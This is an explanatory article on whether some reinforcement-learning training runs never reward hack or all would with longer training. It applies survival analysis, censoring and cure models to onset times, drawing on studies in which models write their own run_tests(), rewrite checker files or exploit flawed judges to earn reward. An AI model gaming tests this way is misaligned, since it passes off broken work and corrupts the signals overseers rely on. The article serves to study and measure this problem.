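# Whether some training runs never reward hack, or all would with longer training

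## Reward hacking, onset times and runs that end before any hack

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns reward in training without doing the task its designers intended. For example, a language model learning to program may learn to replace the tests that grade its code, and so earn full reward for programs that don't work. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and updates strengthen whatever behaviour earned a reward. Partly because of chance, hacking takes hold early in one run and late in another, even with the same model, problems and settings, and some runs end before it takes hold.

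In an invented example, a laboratory runs the same training recipe ten times. The recipe fixes the starting model, the training problems and their order, and the algorithm and its settings. Only the random seed differs, so the model samples different answers in each run. Each run lasts 200 steps. Seven runs start reward hacking between steps 60 and 180, and the other three reach step 200 without hacking.

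The three runs that did not hack may be immune, meaning that they would never have learned the trick under this recipe, however long they were trained. They may also be late, meaning that the laboratory stopped them too early. The count of seven and three does not favour either explanation, and only longer training can distinguish them. About three in ten runs will still be clean at step 2,000 if the three are immune, but perhaps none will be if they are late.

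### How training rewards an exploit

In reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, the model receives a problem and writes an attempt at it, called a rollout. A program gives the rollout a numerical grade, the reward. After a batch of rollouts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely, which completes one training step. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so the update can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces occasionally.

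*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of how to predict when hacking will begin, uses programming exercises that contain an exploit, meaning a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task. The model reads in the prompt that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but it is not shown the function. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the grader runs that version. A rollout earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for passing either the true tests or the model's own, so a model can earn as much by writing a test function that checks nothing as by writing a correct program.

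The algorithm in that experiment, and in most comparable ones, is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced as a variant of an older method that needs less memory. For each problem the model writes a whole group of rollouts, and GRPO grades each of them against the rest of its group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

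advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a version that also restrains changes to the model in two ways. Clipping limits how far a single update can move the model, and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the model's outputs drift away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. Recipes differ in how heavily they weight the KL penalty, and some leave it out.

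Because each rollout is graded relative to its group, the same reward can give a large advantage or none. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against language-model judges with known flaws, using groups of eight rollouts and a reward of one or zero. If a share q of the group earns the reward, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). This is about 2.5 for a lone success and about 0.9 when half the group succeeds. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. According to *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), a substantial part of the computation in GRPO training goes to such groups.

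If no rollout contains the exploit, the update can't reinforce it. If one rollout contains it but all the others in the group solve the problem honestly, the rewards are equal and the exploit isn't reinforced either. It is reinforced most on hard problems, where the rollout that cheats may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. Lyu and colleagues compared twelve pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair shared a judge and a seed, but one trained on hard problems and the other on easy ones. In seven pairs the model adopted an exploit only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it adopt one only on the easy problems. They calculate that an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard problems that it had on the easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

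Exploits can also be very rare at the start. Among 174,760 responses of their untouched model, Lyu and colleagues found 19 that matched any of the 14 cheating patterns they were looking for. Their training used 256 rollouts per step. At that rate one such response turns up about every 36 steps, and it still has to land on a problem where the judge accepts it and where enough of the other rollouts fail. It is easy to see how two runs of one recipe could draw quite different luck. (For their main experiments they raised the rates by planting the patterns in an earlier stage of training. In three control runs without planting, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.)

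### Onset, horizon and censored runs

To compare runs, researchers need to define when a run starts to hack, and the onset time depends on the threshold they choose. Deng and colleagues use the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack, whereas Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, require a quarter of rollouts to hack at two consecutive evaluations.

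The choice of threshold can decide whether a run counts as having hacked. In the programming runs of Beigi and colleagues, the hacking rate passed a quarter at about step 164 and was near 40% at about step 180. Had training ended there, the runs would have counted as hacking under a threshold of a quarter but not a threshold of one half. A run usually crosses one threshold soon after the other, because the rate rises steeply once it begins to rise. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a one-billion-parameter model that received a hidden bonus for using an arbitrary word such as "silver". The share of responses containing the word rose from near zero to about one half in roughly 20 steps. Differences in bonus between rollouts in the same group peaked within two steps of that share crossing one half, and vanished once nearly every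 rollout contained the word. In runs like these, little seems to happen for much of the time before onset.

From here on, onset means the first training step at which the share of rollouts using the exploit passes a threshold, which is one half unless stated otherwise. The horizon is the step at which a run stops. A run that stops before onset is censored, a term from medical statistics. We know only that its onset, if it has one, comes after the horizon.

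Censored runs can look very different from one another. When Prime Intellect chose "Tuesday" as the bonus word for stories about an ancient forest, the word appeared in 0.16% of responses at the start and 47.7% after 100 steps, and was still climbing. The results list its time to reach 50% as more than 100 steps. Another of the company's runs, with a three-billion-parameter model whose prompt gave it permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, "did not hack within 100 steps". A table of onset times would record both runs the same way. But the "Tuesday" run would probably have passed 50% within a few more steps, while the statement about the other run gives no basis for predicting what it would have done with longer training.

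### Survival, hazard and how to enter a censored run

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, uses three quantities to describe such data. The survival function S(t) is the share of runs that have not reached onset by step t. The hazard h(t) is the chance of onset at step t for a run that has not reached it before step t. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the sum of the hazard over all steps up to t.

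Five hypothetical runs show how to estimate them. Each was due to last 200 steps, but a hardware fault ended run C at step 100.

| Run | Last step observed | Outcome | Runs still without onset just before | h at this step | H so far | S so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | onset | 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B | 90 | onset | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | 100 | censored | 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
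| D | 150 | onset | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| E | 200 | censored | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

At each onset, the estimate of S is multiplied by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not hack at that step. Run C counts among the remaining runs until step 100, then drops out without lowering the estimate. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

Multiplying the factors (1 − h) over all steps gives S exactly. When the hazard at each single step is small, the product is almost the same as

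S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

With a hazard of 0.005 at every step, for instance, the product after 200 steps is 0.367 and the exponential is 0.368. The two differ more in the table, where the product is 0.30 and the exponential, exp(−0.95), is 0.39, because with only five runs all the estimated hazard falls on three steps. A real recipe presumably spreads its hazard over hundreds of steps, which makes the exponential form convenient.

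Entering a censored run as "never" can make it look immune to reward hacking when it only stopped early. If the laboratory enters runs C and E this way, the survival curve stays at 0.40 for all time, and two runs in five appear to be immune. But C ran for only 100 steps. Run D had not hacked by step 100 either, but it hacked at step 150. If the fault had stopped D at step 100 instead, the laboratory would have entered D as "never" too.

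Suppose instead that the laboratory records each censored run as if onset had come at its last step. Now S falls to zero at step 200, every run appears to hack, and the average onset is step 120. Deng and colleagues use this convention when they score their predictions, giving a run that never passes the threshold its final step as the onset. This doesn't distort the median onset, one of the figures they report, as long as well over half the runs really do reach onset. But it can't show whether some runs are immune, because it assigns an onset to every run. Entering "never" has the same problem, because it assumes that the censored runs are immune. Leaving the censored runs out is no better, since it discards exactly the runs that took longest, and the average onset drops to step 100.

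A sound analysis uses the fact that a censored run had no onset by its horizon. In a statistical fit, a run with onset at step t contributes the probability of an onset at t, and a censored run contributes S at its horizon. If the hazard is the same at every step and for every run, the best estimate is three onsets in 600 observed steps (60 + 90 + 100 + 150 + 200), or 0.005 per step, which puts the average onset at step 200. But a constant positive hazard implies that every run would eventually hack, so the estimate cannot count as evidence against immune runs.

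All of this requires that runs stop for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as reaching a preset training length or a hardware fault. If engineers halt runs because their outputs have begun to look suspicious, they remove the runs nearest to onset, and the remaining runs make the recipe look safer than it is.

### The question

In these terms, the dispute over the three clean runs is about whether, for a fixed recipe, S(t) levels off above zero or falls to zero as t grows.

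If S(t) levels off above zero, its final level is the immune fraction c, the share of runs that would never reach onset. Medical statisticians, who study the same question in patients who never relapse, call models with c above zero cure models. Because S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard, S(t) levels off above zero when H(t) approaches a finite limit and falls to zero when H(t) grows without bound.

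The recipe has to be fixed because combining runs from different recipes can by itself make a survival curve level off. Of the 21 runs that Lyu and colleagues started from models with planted patterns and trained on hard problems, 12 reached onset, defined as a rise of five percentage points in exploiting answers at two consecutive evaluations, and 9 reached step 300 without it. That split resembles the laboratory's seven and three. But the 21 runs used seven judges and three starting models, and one judge accepted none of the cheating patterns on more than 0.4% of problems, so runs against it had almost no exploit to find. Those runs might make a survival curve for all 21 level off, which would be little evidence about whether the runs of any single recipe divide into those that never hack and those that hack late.

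A fixed recipe must also define what it means to train for longer. Lyu and colleagues kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant throughout, so step 301 would use the same rate as the steps before it. Deng and colleagues lower theirs along a cosine curve. If the length of that curve follows the planned length of the run, the first 200 steps of a 2,000-step run use larger updates than a 200-step run does, so the two runs follow different recipes from early on. S(2,000) is well defined only if the recipe fixes the learning rate and the order of the problems for every step up to 2,000.

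## Survival models with and without an immune fraction

### Immune runs mixed with susceptible ones

The simplest survival curve that levels off above zero divides the runs of a recipe into two groups. A share c of the runs are immune. The rest are susceptible, so each of them would reach onset if training went on for long enough. For all the runs together,

S(t) = c + (1 − c) S_u(t),

where S_u(t) is the share of the susceptible runs that have not reached onset by step t. As training continues S_u falls from one to zero, so S falls from one to c. Statisticians call a survival function proper if it falls to zero, as S_u does, and improper if it stops above zero, as S does here. In *No cure for cure models*, a critical article on the method, immune subjects simply have an event time of infinity.

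This is the mixture cure model, which comes from cancer research. Boag proposed it in 1949, and Berkson and Gage published a version in 1952. Boag had noticed that the survival times of patients who died of cancer roughly followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. As Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024) recount in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, he reasoned that if most patients had been treated early, deaths over the next ten years would follow a similar distribution, but a large group would still be alive and free of symptoms. He concluded that treatment had permanently cured that group. He fitted a lognormal curve with a cured share to records of 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues estimate that share at 0.30 from the same records, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.48. Their estimated curve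 is almost flat after 90 months, though one woman died at 120.6 months.

Suppose that 30% of a recipe's runs are immune and that every susceptible run has a hazard of 0.01 at each step. At the start, 70% of the runs can still hack, so the average hazard is 0.007. By step 200, only 13.5% of the susceptible runs remain clean, and S is 0.39. Susceptible runs make up about a quarter of the clean runs, and the average hazard among clean runs has dropped to 0.0024. By step 500 it is below 0.0002. The average falls because susceptible runs reach onset and the share of immune runs among the clean ones grows, while each run's own hazard stays the same.

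A clean run may be immune or may hack later, and nothing about it shows which. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, advise using the mixture to describe proportions in a population, not to classify individuals. The mixture does give the probability that a run still clean at step t is immune. If an immune group exists, this probability is c/S(t), which is 0.76 at step 200 in the example.

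### A random number of routes to the exploit

The other common cure model, the promotion-time model, is based on the causes of the event. Bremhorst and Lambert (2013), in *Flexible estimation in cure survival models using Bayesian P-splines*, attribute it to work by Yakovlev, Tsodikov, Chen and others in the late 1990s, and explain it using tumour growth. Treatment leaves a patient with a random number of cancerous cells. Each cell takes a random time to grow into a detectable tumour, and the patient relapses when the first tumour becomes detectable. A patient left with no cancerous cells never relapses.

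For training runs, replace the cells with routes to the exploit. A route is one way in which the language model could come upon the exploit and have it reinforced, such as a particular kind of problem on which cheating pays. Let the number of routes in a run follow a Poisson distribution with mean θ, the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events. Let F(t) be the probability that a given route has led to onset by step t, with F rising from zero to one. A run with m routes is still clean at step t if none of them has succeeded, which has probability (1 − F(t))^m. *A modified score function for monotone likelihood* (2026) sets out the remaining step, which is to average this over the possible values of m:

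S(t) = Σ exp(−θ) (θ^m / m!) (1 − F(t))^m = exp(−θ) · exp(θ(1 − F(t))) = exp(−θF(t)).

As F approaches one, S levels off at exp(−θ), the probability that a run has no routes. With θ = 1.2, about 30% of runs have no route, 36% have one, 22% have two and 12% have more. If every run had at least one route, and every route eventually succeeded, there would be no plateau above zero because all runs would hack.

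This curve can also be written as a mixture, with c = exp(−θ) and S_u describing the runs with at least one route. The two models differ in what happens when the recipe changes. If a new set of training problems doubles the average number of routes, the hazard at every step doubles and S(t) is squared, so a plateau of 0.30 drops to 0.09. The runs that hack also tend to start earlier, because they have more routes and the earliest one determines the onset. In the mixture model, a change of recipe could make fewer runs immune without affecting when the others start to hack.

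A second account gives the same survival curve at every step without counting routes. *Exogenous time-varying covariates in double additive cure survival model* (2023) notes that the promotion-time model is also called the bounded cumulative hazard model. Its hazard is θf(t), where f(t) is the rate at which F(t) rises, so the cumulative hazard is θF(t) and can never exceed θ. In this account, all runs share exactly this hazard, which is high at first and then dies away. Some runs get through the dangerous period by luck, and their share is again exp(−θ). In the version with routes, by contrast, the runs that never reward hack had no route to find.

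### Curves that fall to zero

If no run is immune, the survival function S(t) for the whole recipe is proper, meaning it approaches zero as training continues. The simplest example is a constant hazard λ, which gives S(t) = exp(−λt). With λ = 0.006 per step, about 30% of runs have not reward hacked by step 200, and only about 6 in a million have not by step 2,000.

Unlike a constant-hazard model, the Weibull model can describe runs in which onset becomes more or less likely as training goes on. Its survival function is S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard rises over time if k is above one, falls if k is below one, and is constant if k equals one. With k = 0.5, the hazard halves each time the number of steps quadruples, but every run still hacks eventually because the cumulative hazard, √(t/s), grows without limit. Cure models often use the Weibull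 curve for the susceptible group alone, as *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-Up Time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) does.

Boag's lognormal curve is also proper without the cured share. Its hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero. This shape fits the ten-run laboratory example, where no run hacked before step 60, better than a hazard that is highest at the first step. Under this model, the hazard can fall almost to zero even though every run would eventually hack.

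Another proper curve, S(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a), flattens so much that it can look like a plateau. It arises when runs differ in how likely they are to hack. Suppose that each run has its own constant hazard λ, always above zero, and that λ varies between runs according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, with shape a and rate b. The average hazard across runs is then a/b. A run with hazard λ is still clean at step t with probability exp(−λt), and averaging over all possible values of λ gives

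S(t) = ∫ exp(−λt) · [b^a λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ) / Γ(a)] dλ,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity, the bracket is the gamma density, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the density add up to one. The two exponentials combine into exp(−(b + t)λ). What remains is a gamma density with rate b + t in place of b, except for its constant, so the integral of λ^(a−1) exp(−(b + t)λ) is Γ(a)/(b + t)^a. Hence

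S(t) = b^a / (b + t)^a = (1 + t/b)^(−a).

This is the Lomax distribution, which *Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (2018) builds from exponential waiting times in the same way. The hazard for a randomly chosen clean run is a/(b + t), which falls steadily even though each run's own hazard is constant. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explain why in *Heterogeneity's ruses*. The members of a group at highest risk tend to leave first, so the group can follow a pattern quite unlike that of any member.

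With a = 0.5 and b = 20, for example, 29% of runs reach onset in the first 20 steps, and about 1.3% do so between steps 200 and 220. About 30% of runs are still clean at step 200, as in the laboratory example. That share falls to 10% at step 2,000 and 3% at step 20,000. Every run hacks eventually, but the average onset time is infinite because a few runs take extremely long. This is true whenever a is one or less.

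*Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) derives the same decline for a pool of mortgages whose individual risks follow a gamma distribution. It also shows that such a pool can't be distinguished, by observed outcomes alone, from one whose members all share a hazard that falls over time. A falling hazard across a recipe's runs therefore doesn't prove that the chance of hacking falls within any of them.

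The gamma distribution allows hazards as close to zero as one likes, but no run has a hazard of exactly zero. In the example with a = 0.5 and b = 20, about 3.6% of runs have a hazard below 0.00005 per step, which means an average wait of more than 20,000 steps. To make some runs truly immune, one adds a separate group with hazard zero. Wienke, Lichtenstein and Yashin (2003) did this in *A Bivariate Frailty Model with a Cure Fraction for Modeling Familial Correlations*. With a constant baseline hazard, the single-subject version of their model becomes

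S(t) = c + (1 − c)(1 + t/b)^(−a).

A study of 5,857 pairs of Swedish twin sisters fitted related models to the ages at which breast cancer appeared. In the model that allowed for women who would never develop the disease, an estimated 22% of women were susceptible, and the standard deviation of risk among them was about 2.1 times the mean. Without an immune group, it had to be about 5.7 times the mean to fit the same data. Very unequal risks could therefore explain much of what the immune group explained, though the model with an immune group fitted somewhat better (p = 0.04). Whether the times at which reward hacking begins could distinguish between such models depends heavily on how long the training runs last.

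### When the total hazard is finite

If a recipe's hazard falls towards zero, its runs may thus all hack eventually, or some may never hack. A run has a positive chance of never hacking if and only if its total hazard, the limit of H(t) as t goes to infinity, is finite. The same is true in discrete time, provided that no single step has a hazard of one, because the infinite product of the factors (1 − h) is then positive if and only if the sum of the hazards is finite.

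The two hazards compared here both decline toward zero, with t measured in hundreds of steps. The gamma mixture has hazard h(t) = a/(b + t). Its cumulative hazard, H(t) = a ln(1 + t/b), grows slowly but without limit, so every run eventually hacks. The second hazard, h(t) = θ/(1 + t)², comes from a promotion-time model with F(t) = t/(1 + t). Its cumulative hazard, H(t) = θt/(1 + t), never exceeds θ, so a share exp(−θ) of runs never hacks. The table uses a = θ = 1.2 and b = 1 so that both hazards start at the same value.

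| Training steps | H(t) for 1.2/(1 + t) | Clean runs | H(t) for 1.2/(1 + t)² | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2.76 | 6.3% | 1.08 | 34.0% |
| 9,900 | 5.53 | 0.40% | 1.188 | 30.5% |
| 99,900 | 8.29 | 0.025% | 1.1988 | 30.2% |
| without end | infinite | 0% | 1.2 | 30.1% |

For the hazard a/(b + t), each row of the table adds another 2.76 to the total, because the hazard is ten times lower than in the row before but the stretch of training is ten times longer. With the squared denominator, the hazard is a hundred times lower over a stretch ten times longer, so each row adds only a tenth of what the previous one added. More generally, a hazard that falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t)^p has a finite total if p is above one and an infinite total otherwise. The gamma mixture has p = 1, the largest value for which the total is infinite.

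When runs differ, the criterion applies to each run's own hazard, and c is the average of exp(−total hazard) over all runs. In the mixture cure model, immune runs have a total hazard of zero and contribute 1 each, while susceptible runs have an infinite total and contribute 0. In the gamma mixture, each run has a constant positive hazard, so its total is infinite and c is zero. If instead every run has a total of 1.2, each contributes 0.30. A value of c = 0.30 can therefore mean that three runs in ten were never at risk or that every run had a three-in-ten chance of never reward hacking.

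### What "never hacks" can mean

A run might be immune from the first step, with a hazard of zero throughout. Medicine has clear cases, such as the children immune to malaria in a study that Maller and colleagues cite. It is harder to see how immunity would divide the runs of a single training recipe, which differ only in their seeds before the first rollout. A seed might set something lasting at the outset, such as the random initial values of newly added parameters. Otherwise all runs start with the same chance of ever hacking, so none can be immune from the first step unless all are. Differences between runs, including the unequal constant hazards of the gamma mixture, must then come from what the language model happens to sample and learn early in training.

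Other runs might become immune during training. They start with a real chance of hacking, avoid it for a while, and then reach a state from which they will never learn the exploit. This is closer to Boag's case, where all the patients had cancer until treatment cured some of them. The change may be abrupt. If every run had a hazard of 0.006 per step for 200 steps and zero afterwards, about 30% of runs would reach step 200 clean, and all of these would then be immune. The change may also be gradual, with no particular step at which a run becomes immune. Under the hazard 1.2/(1 + t)² in the table, a run that is clean after 900 steps still has a remaining total hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of hacking later.

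A third possibility is that the run can still hack, but its hazard is too low to matter in practice. With a hazard of one in a million per step, a run has a 0.2% chance of hacking within 2,000 steps, so a laboratory that plans a single run of that length can treat it as immune. If the laboratory trains a thousand such runs, however, it should expect about two to hack, and a single run of a million steps would have a 63% chance of hacking. Unlike strict immunity, this practical immunity depends on how much training the laboratory plans.

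Medical statisticians often use "cure" to mean something weaker than permanent immunity. Nobody is immune to death, so in studies of mortality Mudunkotuwa and colleagues interpret the cure fraction as the share of people whose hazard becomes negligible after long enough follow-up. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets*, a study of patients with advanced melanoma, uses "cure" as the name of a type of model and notes that the usual version rules out the event only during the period under consideration. Cancer registries instead compare patients with the general population. In *Estimating and modelling cure in population-based cancer studies*, patients count as statistically cured once their mortality has returned to that of the general population, even though some may still have the disease. *On estimating the time to statistical cure*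 distinguishes this observed return to normal mortality from the stronger claim that a patient will never die of the cancer.

A survival model can use a small long-term hazard instead of a cure fraction. *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models* compares seven cure models fitted to the same data. Five of them estimated the cured share at between 58% and 67%. The best-fitting model estimated it at zero, because its curve for uncured patients was flexible enough to give them a very low but positive long-term risk from the disease. The two descriptions may give a doctor much the same prognosis for a patient's next few years, but they would give very different predictions for a training run extended a hundredfold.

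Researchers sometimes define cure with a tolerance. Silva-Resende and colleagues describe two such definitions, both of which carry over to training runs. Under the first, surviving patients count as cured once fewer than 10% of the patients expected to die of the cancer are still alive. Under the second, they count as cured once each has a 95% probability of belonging to the cured group. In the earlier example, with 30% of runs immune and a hazard of 0.01 in the rest, a clean run would pass the 10% threshold at about step 230 and the 95% threshold at about step 380. Under the gamma mixture without an immune group, a clean run would never pass the 95% threshold, since its probability of being immune is zero at every step.

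## Why every run might find the exploit given enough steps

According to the argument that no run is immune, the starting model produces the exploit with some small probability p in each rollout, so the exploit will appear given enough rollouts. When it does, it earns more reward than most of its group, and the update makes it more likely. This repeats until most rollouts contain the exploit. If this is right, the laboratory's three clean runs would have learned the exploit with more training.

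### How long the first appearance takes

If each of the N rollouts in a step contains the exploit with probability p, independently of the others, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is close to Np when Np is small. In one programming environment, a model used the exploit in about 0.09% of rollouts before training. With 256 rollouts per step, that gives a 21% chance per step. The table compares this with rarer exploits, assuming that p stays the same until the exploit appears.

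| p | Chance per step | Median wait | Runs that sample it within 200 steps | Within 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 21% | 3 steps | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 27 steps | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% | 270 steps | 40% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.026% | 2,700 steps | 5% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0026% | 27,000 steps | 0.5% | 40% |

A 200-step experiment will almost certainly sample the exploit in the top row and miss the one in the bottom row. If an exploit has a probability of one in ten million, 199 of every 200 such experiments would never sample it, but about 72% of 50,000-step runs would sample it at least once.

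Deng and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 64 and found that reward hacking can start earlier with more rollouts. Increasing the batch from 256 to 1,024 rollouts per step would cut the median wait in the bottom row to about 6,800 steps.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a positive probability, so in principle it can produce any text, and p is above zero for every exploit. But an exploit that requires 20 tokens in a row, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has p = 10^−60, and no laboratory will train for long enough to see it. Sampling settings can also reduce p to zero. Lyu and colleagues sample from the full distribution, but Deng and colleagues draw each token only from the most likely ones that together make up 95% of the probability. With that setting, an exploit that depends on a token outside the set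 cannot occur until training brings that token into the set.

Small values of p are also hard to measure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of cheating and tracked how often it exploited programming problems with known loopholes. At the first checkpoint, there were two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, and four types of exploit did not appear until much later in training. The group also tried to estimate the rate by starting the model off with reasoning that led towards cheating and correcting for how unlikely that reasoning was. This gave 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The estimate was too low partly because most early exploits looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning that contained no words about cheating. This suggests that p can be much larger than the chance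 that a model plans to cheat. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, however, so the experiment does not show how reinforcement learning amplifies an exploit. A laboratory that finds no exploit in 10,000 attempts can conclude only that p is probably below 3 in 10,000, which is consistent with a median wait of 9 steps or of 27,000.

### From the first appearance to onset

Whether an appearance helps the exploit depends on its advantage. For a reward of one or zero, *Goldilocks RL* (2026), a paper on choosing problems of suitable difficulty, writes this as (r − q)/√(q(1 − q)), where r is the rollout's reward and q is the share of attempts that earn it. If the grader accepts the exploit with probability f, averaging over accepted and rejected attempts gives an expected advantage of

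(f − q)/√(q(1 − q)).

The expected advantage is positive only if f exceeds q. In one run, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had previously become dominant and predicted that text posing as a system message would replace it. The judge accepted that text on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the model's answers overall, so the expected advantage was only about 0.09, and the exploit never spread. On easy problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of answers, even exploits that started with an expected 9.4 rewards per step did not spread within 300 steps.

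When f does exceed q, the average update makes the exploit more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a mathematical analysis of GRPO, proves a related result. Under mild assumptions, the success rate on a problem converges to a value above the reference model's, where the reference model is the frozen copy that the KL penalty uses. But success here means any answer that earns the reward, so honest solutions could account for the whole gain.

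A simple model gives the speed of the rise. While an exploit is rare, each appearance gives it about the same push, because two appearances seldom fall in the same group. The number of appearances per step is proportional to p. If each step therefore multiplies p by about 1 + kp, where k is the strength of the push, p grows by about kp² per step. Starting from p₀,

p(t) = p₀ / (1 − kp₀t)

for as long as p stays small. The rate hardly moves for most of the wait and then shoots up near step 1/(kp₀). Halfway there, it has only doubled. An exploit that starts out half as common takes twice as long.

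The runs of Lyu and colleagues fit this pattern. They calculated how many rewards per step each exploit would be expected to earn at its starting rate. Across the 12 main runs that reached onset, the onset step was almost exactly inversely proportional to that number (log-log slope −1.03). By onset, the exploits had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. In the main runs, no exploit that started below 1.92 rewards per step reached onset within 300 steps. Another run used a model without planted patterns against a judge that readily accepts them. Its 76,800 rollouts contained five cheating responses, and cheating did not become more frequent.

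A first appearance can therefore come long before onset. With p at one in ten million and a grader that always accepts the exploit, the expected number of rewarded exploits is about 0.000026 per step. Extending the relationship that far would put onset at several million steps rather than 27,000. That estimate is a very long extrapolation from runs of one small model, and a training recipe with larger updates might need far fewer rewards to reach onset. The starting rate alone doesn't predict when onset comes either, since Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can take substantially longer to reach it.

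The number of times an exploit must be rewarded before it becomes common also affects how much the onset time should vary between runs of the same recipe. If one appearance is enough, the standard deviation of the wait is as large as its average, so very late runs are unsurprising. If onset takes 300 appearances at a steady rate, random variation largely averages out, and the standard deviation is only about 6% of the average. A run that stayed clean for twice as long as the others would then need some explanation besides chance.

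Reinforcing the exploit on one problem also does little unless the exploit becomes more likely on others. Deng and colleagues trained on 992 problems in their main environment, usually 16 per step, so each problem came up about once every 62 steps. Their simulator estimates how hacking spreads between problems and identifies those where hacking most encourages hacking elsewhere. Some models may transfer exploits less readily. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, and the group suspects that the newer Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another.

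Raising the starting rate often brings on hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checks the answer, which the models could rewrite. Six of eight models did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated, and several began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One would expect this if their original starting rates had been too low for the length of training. But Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning.

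Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples and varied the share that cheated. One model ended up hacking about 80% of the time whether that share was 5%, 10% or 20%, and the share affected only how quickly it got there. With a share of 5%, the other two models' hacking rates levelled off at about 19% and 40%. If those rates held, neither run would ever reach a 50% threshold for onset, although both had found and learned to use the exploit.

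### Prime Intellect's hidden-word experiments

In May 2026, Prime Intellect published experiments on how the rarity of an exploit affects its rise. The company combined its hidden bonus for an arbitrary word with a visible reward for the task:

reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward.

The visible reward measures how well the text follows the stated instructions, such as writing exactly five sentences without commas. The hidden reward depends only on whether the text contains the word, and w sets its weight. Almost all the experiments trained Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

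To test rarity, the company asked the model only for a story about an ancient forest and trained it separately for each hidden word.

| Hidden word | Share of responses at the start | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

Prime Intellect concludes that a rare hack takes longer to emerge but is still possible, and that any pattern the model produces with a probability above zero will eventually be amplified. In its results, amplification was strong enough to make even "Tuesday", which has no natural place in a forest story, about three hundred times as common.

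These results are much weaker evidence about very rare exploits. At a starting rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" appears in a batch of 128 responses about once every five steps, even before the model learns anything. An exploit with a probability of one in ten million is about 16,000 times rarer. The starting rates are also rough. All six are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company counted words in 640 responses and saw "Tuesday" once. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.87%, so "Tuesday" might not be the rarest word in the table.

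The times also don't give a reliable rule for extrapolation. According to the company, each doubling of the starting rate saves three to five steps above about 1%, and the relationship flattens below that. But in the table, each halving of the rate mostly adds more steps as the rate falls. Going from "forgotten" to "midnight", a fivefold drop in frequency, adds 7 steps. Another fivefold drop, to "copper", adds 27, and halving the rate once more adds over 55. A rule of five steps per halving also can't hold indefinitely. It would bring an exploit with a probability of one in ten million to 50% by about step 104, when the model would have written about 13,300 responses, with only about a 1 in 750 chance that any of them contained the exploit.

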